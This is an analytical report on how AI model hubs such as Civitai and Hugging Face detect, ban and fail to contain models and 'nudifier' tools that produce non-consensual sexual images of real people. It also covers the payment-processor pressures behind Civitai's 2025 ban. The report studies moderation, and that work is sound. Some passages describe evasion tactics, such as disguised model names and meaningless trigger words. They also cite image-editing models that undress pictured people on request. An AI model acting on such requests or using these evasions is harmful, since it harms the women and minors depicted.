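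This is a serious system, and the speed matters because uploaders change their behaviour when rules change. How well the system recognises real people is less clear. Civitai published no error rates and did not explain how the celebrity detection works. The game asks users how explicit an image is, which they can judge without knowing who is in it. In the post, the company also promotes its controls as the reason it regained ordinary card payments, so it was unlikely to say much about their failures.

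Almost all the checks Civitai describes examine text or pictures, and none examines the weights of an uploaded adapter. A model of a real person could therefore pass at upload if it had an invented name and sample images that didn't show who it depicts. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues write in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) that Civitai still depends on users or outsiders to tell it about harmful models. They were discussing models that produce child sexual abuse material, which a hub has the strongest reasons to look for on its own.

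Civitai has another chance to recognise a hidden likeness model when users run it in the on-site generator. They supply the right trigger word themselves, and the image scanner can then examine the face. This should work reasonably well for a film star, though only for pictures made on the site.

### Copies of files already removed

After a hub removes a model, it can compute a hash of the file and refuse any later upload with the same hash. Unlike matching names or faces, this works as well for a private woman as for a celebrity, because the hub only has to recognise a file it has already removed. Hashing takes very little computation and produces practically no false matches. When archivists moved thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face in 2025, a shared list of hashes could have identified every unaltered copy.

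An ordinary hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, even if the model produces the same pictures. A hub could instead compare a property of the weights that small alterations leave intact. Africa and colleagues developed a compact summary of an adapter that barely changed when they rescaled the weights or stored them less precisely. They used it to infer what kind of subject an adapter had learned. They did not test it for finding copies, but it looks well suited to that. No form of matching can catch a model the first time someone uploads it.

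### Running the model

A moderator who distrusts the page can load the adapter and generate a few portraits to see whose face it reproduces. For adults, a clothed portrait is enough, so the moderator need not generate sexual images.

Testing every upload automatically is harder. The hub needs the right base model and a prompt that makes the model generate its subject. An uploader who wants strangers to use a model will normally publish the trigger word, but one who is hiding something may not. Yuan and colleagues note that searching for an effective prompt can take hundreds of attempts per model, and that image classifiers trained on photographs often do worse on synthetic pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues also raise the problem of scale, citing a report that Civitai users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Users do not publish every adapter they train, so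 a hub would have fewer to test, but probably still a large number.

The method cannot be used on models of children, because trying to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, even for someone testing a model.

### Can Hugging Face test its Spaces?

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it would not be technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across its platform. Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, cited a WIRED article for this statement in a letter to the company dated July 30, 2026. She asked whether the company had tried either measure and what exactly had prevented it, and set a deadline of August 20.

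On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that bears on the question. Its July study had found that few popular Spaces checked their outputs, and some people had responded that nobody could moderate Spaces because they consist of arbitrary user-written code. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) answers that most popular Spaces share an interface. Of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a framework for building AI demonstrations that also lets other programs operate them. A testing program can therefore submit a picture to most of these Spaces and collect the result without a human visiting the page.

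The prototype checks whether the resulting picture contains sexual content and whether the face still matches the person in the original picture. Existing software can detect sexual content by looking for exposed body parts or by classifying the picture as a whole. Both checks are necessary because a nude picture of an invented person is not NCII. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found multiple Spaces that could undress whoever appeared in a photograph.

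This method works for private people too, since the tester supplies the face and the software only has to compare two pictures. That is an advantage because few of the requests in the group's earlier experiment concerned public figures.

The two-page technical note does not report error rates, how many Spaces the system tested, or how many it flagged. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary and that nudity detectors can miss sexualised images of clothed people. The 83% figure comes from a small group of popular Spaces and may not hold for the rest. A developer could also change a Space after it had passed.

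Hugging Face's statement and the prototype do not directly contradict each other. The company meant filtering every prompt or output as people use the site, which may well be impractical when developers can write a Space however they like. AI Forensics tested what particular Spaces can do, which requires only occasional visits. Even if the company is right about universal filtering, it could regularly test the most popular image editors and suspend those that fail. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply to Hassan or to the technical note. According to the letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors use, and said it was working on the problem.

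The prototype is much less informative about likeness models, because the adapter supplies the face and the tester has no original photograph to compare it with. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition for cases where the user supplies no picture, but this raises the database problem again.

### Examining a model without making pictures

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out what an image model has learned without using it to generate images. Some run the model partway and record what happens inside it, while others examine only the weights.

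The method most relevant to likeness models is the one in *What Lurks Within?*, which tests whether a model has learned a particular subject. An image generator of this kind learns by removing noise from pictures. During training, the software takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ sets how much of the original picture remains at step t. The model receives the noisy picture xₜ and must predict ε. An adapter trained on photographs of one woman should make the model process noisy photographs of her differently from the base model. Yuan and colleagues measure that difference in the later steps of noise removal, when the prompt has little influence, so the auditor does not need to know the trigger word.

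The researchers tested the method on 320 models they had trained and 690 from Civitai. Of the Civitai models, 174 depicted celebrities and the rest depicted cartoon, film and video-game subjects. The method was right more than 90% of the time and ran 18 to 40 times faster than earlier methods.

The auditor needs a small set of reference pictures of the person, so the method can test whether a model depicts a particular person, but not whether it depicts some unspecified real person. Checking every upload against a long list would also take a lot of computation. Testing 100,000 uploads separately against each of the 8,243 people on Wagner and Cetinic's list would take more than 800 million comparisons.

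Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted a method that needs no reference pictures, because holding pictures of child abuse is illegal. They feed a model random noise with no prompt, record the activity in its inner layers and average the results over many runs. A classifier then learns which patterns go with which type of training material. Authorised organisations gave them access to 126 adapters made for generating child sexual abuse material, spread across three base models, and the classifier recognised all of them. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adapters for two of the base models and 4.2% for Flux, where security restrictions had limited the team to 4 runs per adapter instead of 512.

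The results are impressive, but the sample was small. A detector that missed one such adapter in every hundred would still have a better than one-in-four chance of catching all 126. The researchers caution against expecting near-perfect detection on a working site. They also looked only for adapters trained directly on the forbidden material, so the method does not cover two adapters that look harmless on their own and that someone later combines.

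#### Reading the weights alone

The method of Africa and colleagues does not run the model at all. In the simplest case, the change ΔW that an adapter makes after learning one subject has this form:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

For an input x, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w to the layer's output. The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, w is the direction in which it changes the output, and γ sets the strength of the change. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers w from ΔW, the adapter's change to the layer's weights, whatever the value of γ. Real adapters can change a layer's output in several directions, so the researchers take the strongest direction from each of several layers and join them into a single list of numbers, which has 12,480 entries for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An ordinary computer can do this without a graphics card.

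They trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects in seven categories, including faces, birds and textures, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell the categories apart. Its average AUROC was 0.976. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random example of the right category above a random example from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This score slightly overstates how well the classifier worked, because when it had to pick one category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged across the categories was 76%.

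It did better at separating adapters trained on the faces of children, youths and adults, scoring 0.993. The score dropped to 0.83 when the team trained the adapters to produce those faces only in response to a trigger word, and innocuous images otherwise. The paper compares this with a chance level of 0.33, but chance on this measure is 0.5, so the margin over chance is smaller than it looks. Adapters trained on children's faces remained the easiest to detect, at 0.96.

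A hub could use such a detector to find adapters that have learned a human face, regardless of how their pages describe them, but not yet to enforce a rule about real people. The team built its age groups from synthetic faces for ethical reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the weights of a model of a real woman differ from those of a model of an invented one. There is little reason to expect a difference, since the training process is the same. Each detector also works for only one base model, and two evasion techniques were moderately effective, though the researchers withheld the details.

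Other work suggests that weights can reveal more than a broad category. *W2T* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts facial features from the weights of adapters trained on groups of celebrity photographs. This falls short of identifying a person. A hub might get closer by training several adapters on each celebrity in a list and comparing new uploads with them, but this would again leave out private people.

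Relying on weights alone may be a mistake. Africa and colleagues got their best results on the seven categories by combining their method with the one that records a model's inner activity. For adapters of language models, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports a stronger signal from inner activity and generated text than from weight statistics. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with several such layers but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

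### What a good detector would mean in practice

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads and 5% of them are likeness models. Its detector catches 95% of the likeness models and wrongly flags 2% of the other uploads. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a detector for models of real people can be this accurate.

There are 5,000 likeness models, of which the detector finds 4,750 and misses 250. It also flags 1,900 of the 95,000 innocent files. The hub therefore has 6,650 flagged files, and 71% of the flags are right. If p is the share of likeness models, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of innocent files that it wrongly flags, the general formula is:

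share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p, the share of models that depict real people. Before the ban, about 15% of Civitai's adapters carried the site's mark for real people. A successful ban should lower that share among new uploads, so a larger proportion of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

| Likeness models among 100,000 uploads | Found | Missed | Innocent files flagged | Flags that are right |
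|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,250 | 750 | 1,700 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 1,900 | 71% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |

A hub that deleted flagged files automatically would, in the 5% case, remove the work of up to 1,900 people who had done nothing wrong. Human review would prevent most of these mistaken deletions. At five minutes a file, one person could review 6,650 files in about 14 working weeks, which a company of any size could afford. But a reviewer who doesn't recognise the face has the same difficulty as the software, and may have to ask the uploader where the training pictures came from.

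The average detection rate can also hide poor protection for private people. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 likeness models depict famous people and the other 500 depict private people. A detector that caught every model of a famous person but only half of those of private people would still catch 95% overall, and all 250 models it missed would depict private people.

### What a report by the person shown can add

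When a woman reports a model of herself, she can give moderators information the hub lacks. She can tell them that the face is hers and that she did not agree to the model, and she can provide photographs for comparison. The hub then only has to decide whether the model reproduces one known person, which existing tools can do fairly well.

The hub could also use her photographs to look for other models of her, including any under a false name. Yuan and colleagues' method suits this because it works from reference pictures. They tested it on celebrities, whose faces the base model may already have learned. The contrast between the base model and the adapter might therefore be sharper for a private woman, though that needs testing.

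Searching a whole collection for models of one woman would produce many false matches. If the method wrongly matched her to only 1% of 200,000 adapters, moderators would have to rule out about 2,000 files. They could shorten the list by first using the weights to discard adapters that had not learned a face, then generating a clothed portrait from each of the rest. If she wanted the hub to check later uploads too, she would have to let it keep her photographs or a numerical summary of them.

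All of this depends on her learning that the model exists. A friend who recognises her could report it sooner, but a stranger who finds the page usually can't tell any better than the moderator whether she is real.

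## What payment companies and other suppliers made hubs do

Civitai banned models of real people on May 22, 2025, before it had a reliable way to recognise them. It said it had to finish removing the models that week and called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." Civitai stopped taking credit cards on May 23.

A hub like Civitai relies on other companies for card payments, for the computing power behind its on-site generator and for the base models that its users modify. Any of them can set conditions or leave. Between 2023 and 2026 Civitai had trouble with all three kinds of supplier, but only the payment companies seem to have changed how it moderated models of real people.

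### How a card payment reaches a hub

Suppose someone buys $5 of Buzz, Civitai's credits. The payment request goes through several companies:

1. The site sends the card details to its payment processor, such as Stripe.
2. The processor passes the request to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on behalf of merchants.
3. The acquiring bank sends it over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
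4. The network forwards it to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses the payment.

The rules pass down the same chain from the card network, which sets conditions for the acquiring banks and can fine a bank if a merchant breaks them. To protect themselves, the banks require processors to follow these conditions, and the processors require the same of the sites. Like Steam, a hub may never hear from the networks directly, only from a processor that may be more cautious than the networks require.

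A payment processor has little to gain by defending one difficult customer. In 2023, Stripe's standard fee was 2.9% of each payment plus 30 cents, or 44.5 cents on a $5 purchase. About 29,500 people bought Buzz in April 2025. If each had made one $5 purchase at that rate, the processor would have collected about $13,000 that month, before paying the bank and the card network their shares. The actual amount was probably higher, since many users will have spent more, but it would still have been small compared with the cost of a serious dispute with a card network.

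Some processors, known in the industry as high-risk processors, specialise in businesses that others refuse, such as pornography and gambling. They usually charge more. They also depend on the card networks, so a site that moves to one must still follow the networks' rules.

A hub that sells credits is especially vulnerable to losing card payments. It has to pay for computing whenever somebody generates an image, and it covers that cost through many small purchases by individuals, who mostly expect to pay by card. If Civitai lost card payments, its users could not buy credits from one another instead without breaking the site's rules, because its *Creator Program v2 TOS* forbids selling Buzz, the site's credits, outside the site for money or cryptocurrency.

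### Stripe stayed and OctoML left

In September 2023 Stripe was processing Civitai's payments, even though its published rules excluded pornography, adult services and online dating. In *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, 404 Media found that Stripe also served Mage.Space, a site that ran some of the same models and let only paying subscribers generate sexual images. Stripe did not answer the reporter's questions.

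Civitai sold much less then. It took donations and offered a $5 monthly membership with badges and early access to new features, so Stripe's connection to any sexual image was fairly remote. The connection became closer as Civitai came to rely on selling credits for its generator.

Stripe did enforce its rule elsewhere. A Free Speech Coalition spokesman said that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in one of the group's surveys had reported being banned by Stripe. A strict rule evidently did not guarantee that Stripe would act against an AI site, perhaps because nobody at the company had classed Civitai as an adult business.

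OctoML, a computing company that ran Civitai's on-site generator on Amazon's servers, was the first supplier to leave Civitai over its content. On December 5, 2023, 404 Media published an investigation, based partly on leaked internal messages, which reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography." Within days, OctoML installed a filter that blocked all sexual images, and it then ended its relationship with Civitai.

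Civitai gave users a link to complain to OctoML and said it was looking for a supplier "who believes in the open source way." By that Saturday morning it had found a candidate, and it told users that sexual images might be back the next day.

The press investigation also had a more direct effect. On the day it appeared, Civitai added two safeguards to its generator. One blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. The other was an embedding, a small file that steers a model's output, which Civitai automatically applied to prompts with mature themes to prevent images of children. By that evening, it had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. The celebrity filter stopped requests for two very famous singers, but 404 Media could still generate sexual images of other celebrities.

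Neither measure affected the likeness models, which people could still download. OctoML's departure therefore inconvenienced Civitai somewhat but didn't change its hosting policy. Many companies rent out computing power, so a hub can replace one supplier with another without changing its rules much. Replacing a payment processor is harder because the alternatives mostly use the same two card networks.

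### From the ultimatum to the ban

In an October post, Civitai (2025) said its payment trouble had begun in January 2025. It wrote that processors, which it did not name, had told it to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not have satisfied them. Civitai was writing for users who disliked its new restrictions, so it had a reason to make the demand sound absolute.

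In April, Civitai hid likeness content, ended payments for it, and banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily fluids, 404 Media reported. These changes were a compromise if the January demand was as sweeping as Civitai says.

The compromise failed, and on May 19 or 20 (404 Media's reports differ by a day), Civitai announced that its processor was cutting it off. From May 23, users would no longer be able to use cards to buy Buzz or start a new membership. LA Weekly attributed the decision to the processor's discomfort with AI-generated pornography.

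Civitai banned models of real people between the announcement and the cut-off, to satisfy a different set of companies. The old processor apparently objected to pornography, which Civitai kept. The specialist partners that Civitai hoped to win over could presumably accept pornography, but they would not continue talks while the site hosted models of real people. This would make sense if they were used to serving adult sites, because such processors expect a site to show that its performers agreed to appear, and nobody could show that for most of Civitai's likeness models.

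Giving up likeness models also cost Civitai less than giving up sexual content would have. Likeness models were a minority of the site's adapters and had attracted little in tips, whereas sexual content was a far larger part of what people did there.

### Five months without cards

Civitai gave up its likeness models but did not get card payments back. It turned to gift cards and, in June, to cryptocurrency, and also tried a peer-to-peer payment service. Between April and September 2025, the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 to 13,800. The bans on real people and on some sexual content may have driven a few buyers away, but the loss of card payments probably caused most of the fall.

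Tensor.Art followed in July with restrictions on both pornographic models and models of celebrities, 404 Media reported. Civitai had given up only the celebrity models.

Civitai regained card payments through a separate site. In August it had launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of its collection without sexual content. On October 13 it turned this into a standalone service with its own currency, Green Buzz, which people could buy by credit card through Stripe. Stripe had served Civitai in 2023 despite its own rule on adult content, and the new service was designed to comply with that rule.

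Civitai gave its moderation much of the credit for Civitai Green getting card payments, but the old site had much the same moderation and still could not get them. The obvious difference was that Civitai Green had no pornography. Civitai also said that open model sharing made even high-risk processors nervous, which suggests that they worried about model downloads as well as images.

The deal with Stripe led Civitai to restrict Blue Buzz, the free credits that users could earn on the original site. Users had been able to spend them on any image the rules allowed. Civitai now limited them to safe-for-work images, partly because its payment processor required it and partly, it said, to stop people from testing its safeguards for free. Users could still spend the credits on training adapters, which Civitai classed as safe-for-work "infrastructure", and could then use those adapters to generate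 images elsewhere.

Suppliers other than payment companies also made demands in 2025. After Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, changed its terms, Civitai stopped allowing new mature content made with a list of the company's models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, though people could still download them. The effect on likeness models was probably slight, because the change was not specifically about real people and exempted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two older versions that remained popular for adapters. A base-model developer could in principle put much more pressure on a hub.

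### The 2026 split

In October 2025 Civitai promised that its main site would remain the "freedom-first platform". But in April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, the company made its main site safe for work and moved mature content to a second site, Civitai.red, largely because of pressure from mainstream payment processors.

Civitai's changelogs from August to November 2026, collected by Releasebot, confirm the division. They describe two sites running side by side, each with its own terms of service, and a main site that does not show mature content. They do not date the split, but Gridinsoft, a security company, first checked the second site on April 17, according to its *Civitai.red Reputation Review* (2026), which is consistent with the reported split.

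How people pay on the second site is less certain. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says Civitai moved its full catalogue there and that the mature side takes only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor that advertises its own card payments, so it benefits from stressing that limit. The changelogs do show that Civitai accepts cryptocurrency and that the main site uses Green Buzz, the currency introduced for card buyers.

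| Period | Site | Sexual content | Main way to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Main site | Allowed | Cryptocurrency and gift cards |
| October 2025 | Civitai Green | Not allowed | Credit cards |
| Since April 2026 | Main site | Not allowed | Credit cards |
| Since April 2026 | Civitai.red | Allowed | Cryptocurrency, according to Sogni |

The two sites are less separate than they appear in the table. Since November 2026, a model's owner has been able to give it a different title, description and cover on each site. Civitai checks the main site's version of these for mature content, but the model has the same files, reviews and download count on both sites. A visitor to the main site could therefore see a modest cover and download the same file that the second site advertises with explicit pictures. Card companies have obtained cleaner listings on the main site and a cleaner generator,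 but less control over the files.

### Does the ban hold where nobody pays by card?

Civitai.red, which takes no cards, is a rough test of why Civitai bans models of real people. If Civitai kept the ban only to satisfy card companies, we would expect it to allow these models again on Civitai.red, especially since it had told users it hoped to bring some of them back.

Civitai does not appear to have lifted the ban on the second site. The changelogs record several changes to that site's terms, but none removes it. In September 2026, Civitai dropped the second site's rule against sexual content involving "mind-altered states", a category it had banned during the payment dispute of April 2025. It also relaxed a minor rule about flatulence, and it left the main site's terms unchanged. So Civitai can set different rules for the two sites, and it has been willing to loosen some restrictions from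 the payment dispute on the site where card companies matter less.

A changelog is weaker evidence than the wording of the terms, and neither shows how strictly Civitai enforces the ban. Enforcement may have weakened in October 2026, when Civitai stopped checking the captions that users attach to their training pictures. It now checks only the trigger word, so someone training an adapter on photographs of a real woman could avoid detection by choosing a meaningless trigger word, as many makers do anyway.

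Even if the ban holds in practice, it may not reflect a new belief in consent. Civitai still needs Stripe for its main site, and a card company could object to what the same business does on its second site, particularly when the two sites share files. The systems for members who pay by card and those who pay in cryptocurrency are also partly connected, since winners of contests on Civitai.red can take their prizes in Green Buzz. Card companies therefore don't directly control the second site, but they could still influence it.

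The law is another possible reason, since it applies whatever currency people use. Or Civitai may simply have kept most of the old list. It also kept its ban on incest content on the second site, though it has since clarified which characters the ban covers.

The split is evidence that the ban did not depend solely on one payment contract. Those talks produced no card service for the original site, yet the ban is apparently still in place a year and a half later. A supplier's demand seems to have started the rule, but continuing dependence on suppliers, legal risk and habit may now be enough to keep it.

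### Which pressure caused the ban

In May 2025, Civitai attributed its policy change to its payment partners and new laws, and did not mention the press. 404 Media, which had been reporting on the site since 2023, listed both the payment companies and its own coverage as causes. Both had a reason to prefer their own account. Civitai could deflect its users' anger by blaming outsiders, and news outlets like to see their work get results.

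Press exposure came long before any other pressure. In August 2023, 404 Media described how people combined likeness models with sexual ones, and its December investigation led to the celebrity filter within a day. The bad publicity was enough to change the generator and scare off a computing supplier, but not to make Civitai remove the likeness models, which it went on hosting for another 17 months.

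The EU's AI Act does not explain the timing of the ban well. It became law in 2024, and nothing in it obviously required a ban in one particular week of May 2025. Civitai forbade bounties for models of real people in August 2024, the month the Act came into force, but this may well be a coincidence.

The Take It Down Act, the US law against sharing NCII, is a more plausible explanation for the ban. President Trump signed it on May 19, three days before the ban. Civitai had already begun to restrict likeness content in April, but by then the bill was well advanced in Congress and the company could anticipate it. However, the Act covers intimate images, so a company responding only to this law could have removed much less than Civitai did, which took down even the mildest portraits.

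Payment pressure explains the date and the deadline. Civitai was about to lose its income from card payments, and it said its prospective partners required the change that week. It cited the laws as background to the decision and said it had to comply to stay accessible and keep paying creators.

A comparison with other hubs supports this explanation. Civitai, Tensor.Art and Hugging Face all had American users and faced much the same new law. Only Civitai and Tensor.Art sold image generation to individuals, and only they introduced broad restrictions that summer. Both said payment companies were the reason. If the law or the press had been decisive, Hugging Face should have introduced similar restrictions, since 404 Media also wrote critically about it after users moved thousands of Civitai's banned models there. Three companies make a very small sample, and they differ in other ways, but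 the pattern is hard to explain without the payment companies.

The causes also overlap, because a new federal law gives payment processors a reason to drop a customer that newspapers have linked to sexual deepfakes. 404 Media had raised this issue with Stripe for a 2023 article, in which Hany Farid, an image forensics expert, asked why payment and cloud companies supported such sites. Press coverage may therefore have mattered a good deal by making suppliers nervous. This is documented for OctoML, but it remains a reasonable guess for the payment companies, which have not explained their decisions.

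The evidence best supports payment pressure as the immediate cause of the ban. The press probably helped create that pressure and the new laws probably added to it, but it is impossible to say by how much.

### Why Hugging Face felt less of it

Hugging Face, the larger hub, makes its money differently. Its site menu, as shown on Civitai's profile page there, lists paid individual accounts, enterprise plans and support, storage, and services for running models. Many of these products are for companies that build AI software, and none is a credit for generating pictures of real people.

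When a user bought Buzz and generated a sexual image with it, the payment processor took a share of the sale. Someone who downloads a likeness model from Hugging Face usually pays nothing, so a processor has no payment to refuse. To act, it would have to threaten to cut off all of Hugging Face's card payments over files that make up a tiny fraction of the site's nearly three million models.

Hugging Face could also survive such a threat more easily, because large business customers can often pay by invoice or bank transfer, which card networks do not control. Civitai's individual buyers had no equally convenient alternative, as the fall in Buzz purchases showed.

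The difference is one of degree. Hugging Face presumably takes cards for its individual accounts, and it sells computing power that can run image editors. If journalists showed that people were paying for that power and using it to undress women in photographs, a payment processor would have the same reason to object as Civitai's did. So far there is no public sign that any payment company has pressed Hugging Face over likeness models. The pressure has come from reporters, researchers and, since July 2026, Senator Hassan, none of whom can cut off its income at four days' notice.

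## Whether removal reduced access or moved it elsewhere

Hugging Face was under so little pressure in 2025 that it was an obvious place to put the models Civitai was about to delete. Within two months of Civitai's ban, thousands of them were there. Most of the deleted models did not turn up on Hugging Face, however, and those that did were harder for a newcomer to find, so the reuploads only partly support critics' argument that bans just move the problem.

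After a ban, the files can move to another host. People can also switch from likeness models to image editors that need only one photograph. A hub can delete copied files, but deleting every likeness model would not stop anyone from using an editor.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai users began archiving models on the chat service Discord in early May 2025 and sped up after Civitai announced its ban on May 22. 404 Media reported that by July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and putting them on Hugging Face. Some shared a program that copied models there in batches.

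Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media's reporter a list of at least 50,000 deleted models, with each one's name, old address and hash. Without this list, an outsider could not have measured whether removal reduced access or moved it elsewhere. The reporter compared the list with the archivists' own index and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

A casual visitor would not have noticed the disguised models, because the uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model" and nothing on their pages identified the person. Only the index, which the archivists kept on a separate website, connected each disguised file with its original name and sample pictures.

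This made the models harder to find for anyone searching Hugging Face for an actress's name, including the actress herself. On Civitai, her name was usually on the model's page and she could ask the company to remove the model, but on Hugging Face she would first have had to learn that the archive existed.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media found 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about a tenth at most. That fits one archivist's admission in May that the group could not save many thousands of models.

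But the figure covers only one host in one month. The archivists were still uploading in July, so a later count might have been higher. They may also have stored copies on other sites, and the index would not include a model that its maker had moved without telling them. The figure also excludes copies on people's own computers. By December 2024 people had downloaded Civitai's celebrity models about 14.9 million times, and the ban did not delete the copies they had kept.

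### Which models survived

A tenth of the models could also meet much more than a tenth of the demand if the archivists saved the most popular ones first, though it is unclear whether they did. In the December 2024 data from Hawkins and colleagues, the hundred most downloaded celebrity models made up 0.3% of the collection but about 10% of the downloads.

The number of people depicted also matters, because deleting five of six adapters that reproduce the same actress leaves her almost as exposed as before. Wagner and Cetinic could identify 8,243 people in Civitai's likeness models, so 5,000 surviving models could in principle depict more than half of them. The real number was probably lower because famous women tended to have several models each, but 404 Media did not report how many different people its 5,000 models depicted.

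Removal may have helped less famous women most. Suppose Civitai hosted one model of a woman with a few thousand followers, and it had been downloaded forty times. A volunteer working to a deadline would have had little reason to save it, and few people would have had a copy to re-upload. This is a guess about how archivists chose what to save, but someone could check it using the researchers' list and the index. If it is right, the ban worked best for people whose models were hardest to defend as fan art or satire.

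### What Hugging Face took down

When Transformer sent Hugging Face its list of models in July 2025, the company removed only some of them. Those it left up included a video model of an actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. Transformer briefly looked again at the accounts responsible and found many more models clearly meant for sexual images. Hugging Face had apparently not checked what else the same people had uploaded.

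Transformer did not report how many addresses it had sent or how many models disappeared, so we cannot calculate a removal rate. The test was also unusually favourable to the company's reporting system, because the request came from journalists about to publish. We should not assume that a woman reporting a model of herself would get a faster or more complete response.

Some of these models were on Hugging Face before Civitai announced its ban. One had been there for almost five months by July 2025. Hawkins and colleagues had already found 197 likeness models among the more popular models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Even a few of the 5,000 models that 404 Media traced may have been on both sites before the ban. Counting every likeness model on Hugging Face after May 2025 as displaced would therefore overstate how many moved because of the ban.

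A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the accounts from its earlier investigation still seemed to exist, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. A sexual model of a teenage-looking actress, one of the worst cases from 2025, was gone, but the site still hosted many models for making sexual images of famous women, including some who had become famous as teenagers.

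One account had more than a dozen models of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Their file names showed they were meant for use with a base model known mainly for pornography. Searching for that base model's name would have been a good way for Hugging Face to start finding these models. It did not need face recognition, or even the list of hashes that would have exposed the disguised copies.

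The 2026 investigation is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but poor evidence of how many models remained. Transformer looked for bad examples and found them, but it did not repeat 404 Media's count, so Hugging Face might by then have deleted most of the 5,000 archived models or very few of them.

### Copies beyond Hugging Face

There is less evidence about other hosts. Tensor.Art, another obvious destination, restricted celebrity models that same summer. The archive examined in *From Celebrities to Anyone* is evidence that deleted models can survive for a long time, but it can't be used to estimate what share survived because it contains only the models that somebody saved.

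The same study found 864 openly sexual adapters on 4chan most of a year after Civitai's ban, so people already in groups that make sexual fakes evidently still had plenty to use. The brief rise in shared resources that *It Takes a Forum* recorded about two months after the ban could mean that members lost their usual source, spent a few weeks rebuilding a supply and then carried on, but other explanations are possible because the researchers did not trace individual files.

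Keyword searches of the mainstream hubs, like the one by Wang and colleagues, are unlikely to show whether removal reduced access or moved it elsewhere, because they miss pages with generic titles such as "Test model". As uploaders get better at hiding models, these searches will increasingly exaggerate the success of a ban.

But hiding a model does keep out some would-be users, because they have to learn that the archive exists and then run the file somewhere else. Nobody has measured how many gave up.

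### Editors that need one photograph

Someone who can't find a model of a particular woman can upload her photograph to an image editor instead. People were doing this long before Civitai banned anything. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identifies 2023 as the turning point for these "nudifiers". That year, girls in at least nine countries learned that male classmates had used AI to turn their photographs into nudes. The boys needed only an internet connection and one picture. Civitai had opened in November 2022, so likeness models and nudifiers developed over the same period.

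Likeness models are still better at showing the same person in many poses and scenes, but that advantage is shrinking. According to Indicator, more and more nudifiers can turn one photograph of a person into a short explicit video or a picture of them in a sexual pose.

The best evidence about such editors on Hugging Face comes from Bouchaud and Semenzin's July 2026 study for AI Forensics. Its three tests together cover most of the steps between a user's request and an abusive picture.

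In the first test, seven of nine leading image-editing models complied with a single short, direct request to undress the person pictured, though the researchers did not try to get around any safeguard. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

The researchers reviewed the code behind nearly 500 popular Spaces and found a check on the output in only 3%, or about 15. Most of those used the ready-made safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. Adding it takes a few lines of code, so difficulty probably wasn't the reason most other developers left it out.

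For the third test, the researchers set up their own Spaces, which recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. Users sent 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. The researchers classified them with an AI model and checked a subset by hand.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
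| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. The researchers had not advertised their Spaces as sexual and had told users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to.

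### How far the request figures can be trusted

Spaces on Hugging Face are likely to attract an unusually large share of users with sexual requests, because the best-known products refuse those requests and these users go looking for a tool that does not. Anyone who wants to remove a background can use ChatGPT, Gemini or dozens of other products. The 73% figure therefore does not mean that most people who edit images with AI want to undress someone. The experiment probably did detect displacement, in the sense that users turned away by mainstream editors moved to Spaces, but not displacement from Civitai.

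Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because their Spaces, unlike some others on the site, were not labelled as sexual. This reasoning is fair for Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but less convincing for the most popular general editors, which presumably get more visitors who want to fix ordinary pictures. An unknown new Space may particularly attract people who are trying one tool after another.

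The number of people behind the requests is also unknown. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, and they removed only duplicate requests. Someone who received an error message might have reworded a request ten times and been counted ten times. People who wanted a photograph restored would perhaps have given up sooner than those making sexual requests, which would increase the sexual share.

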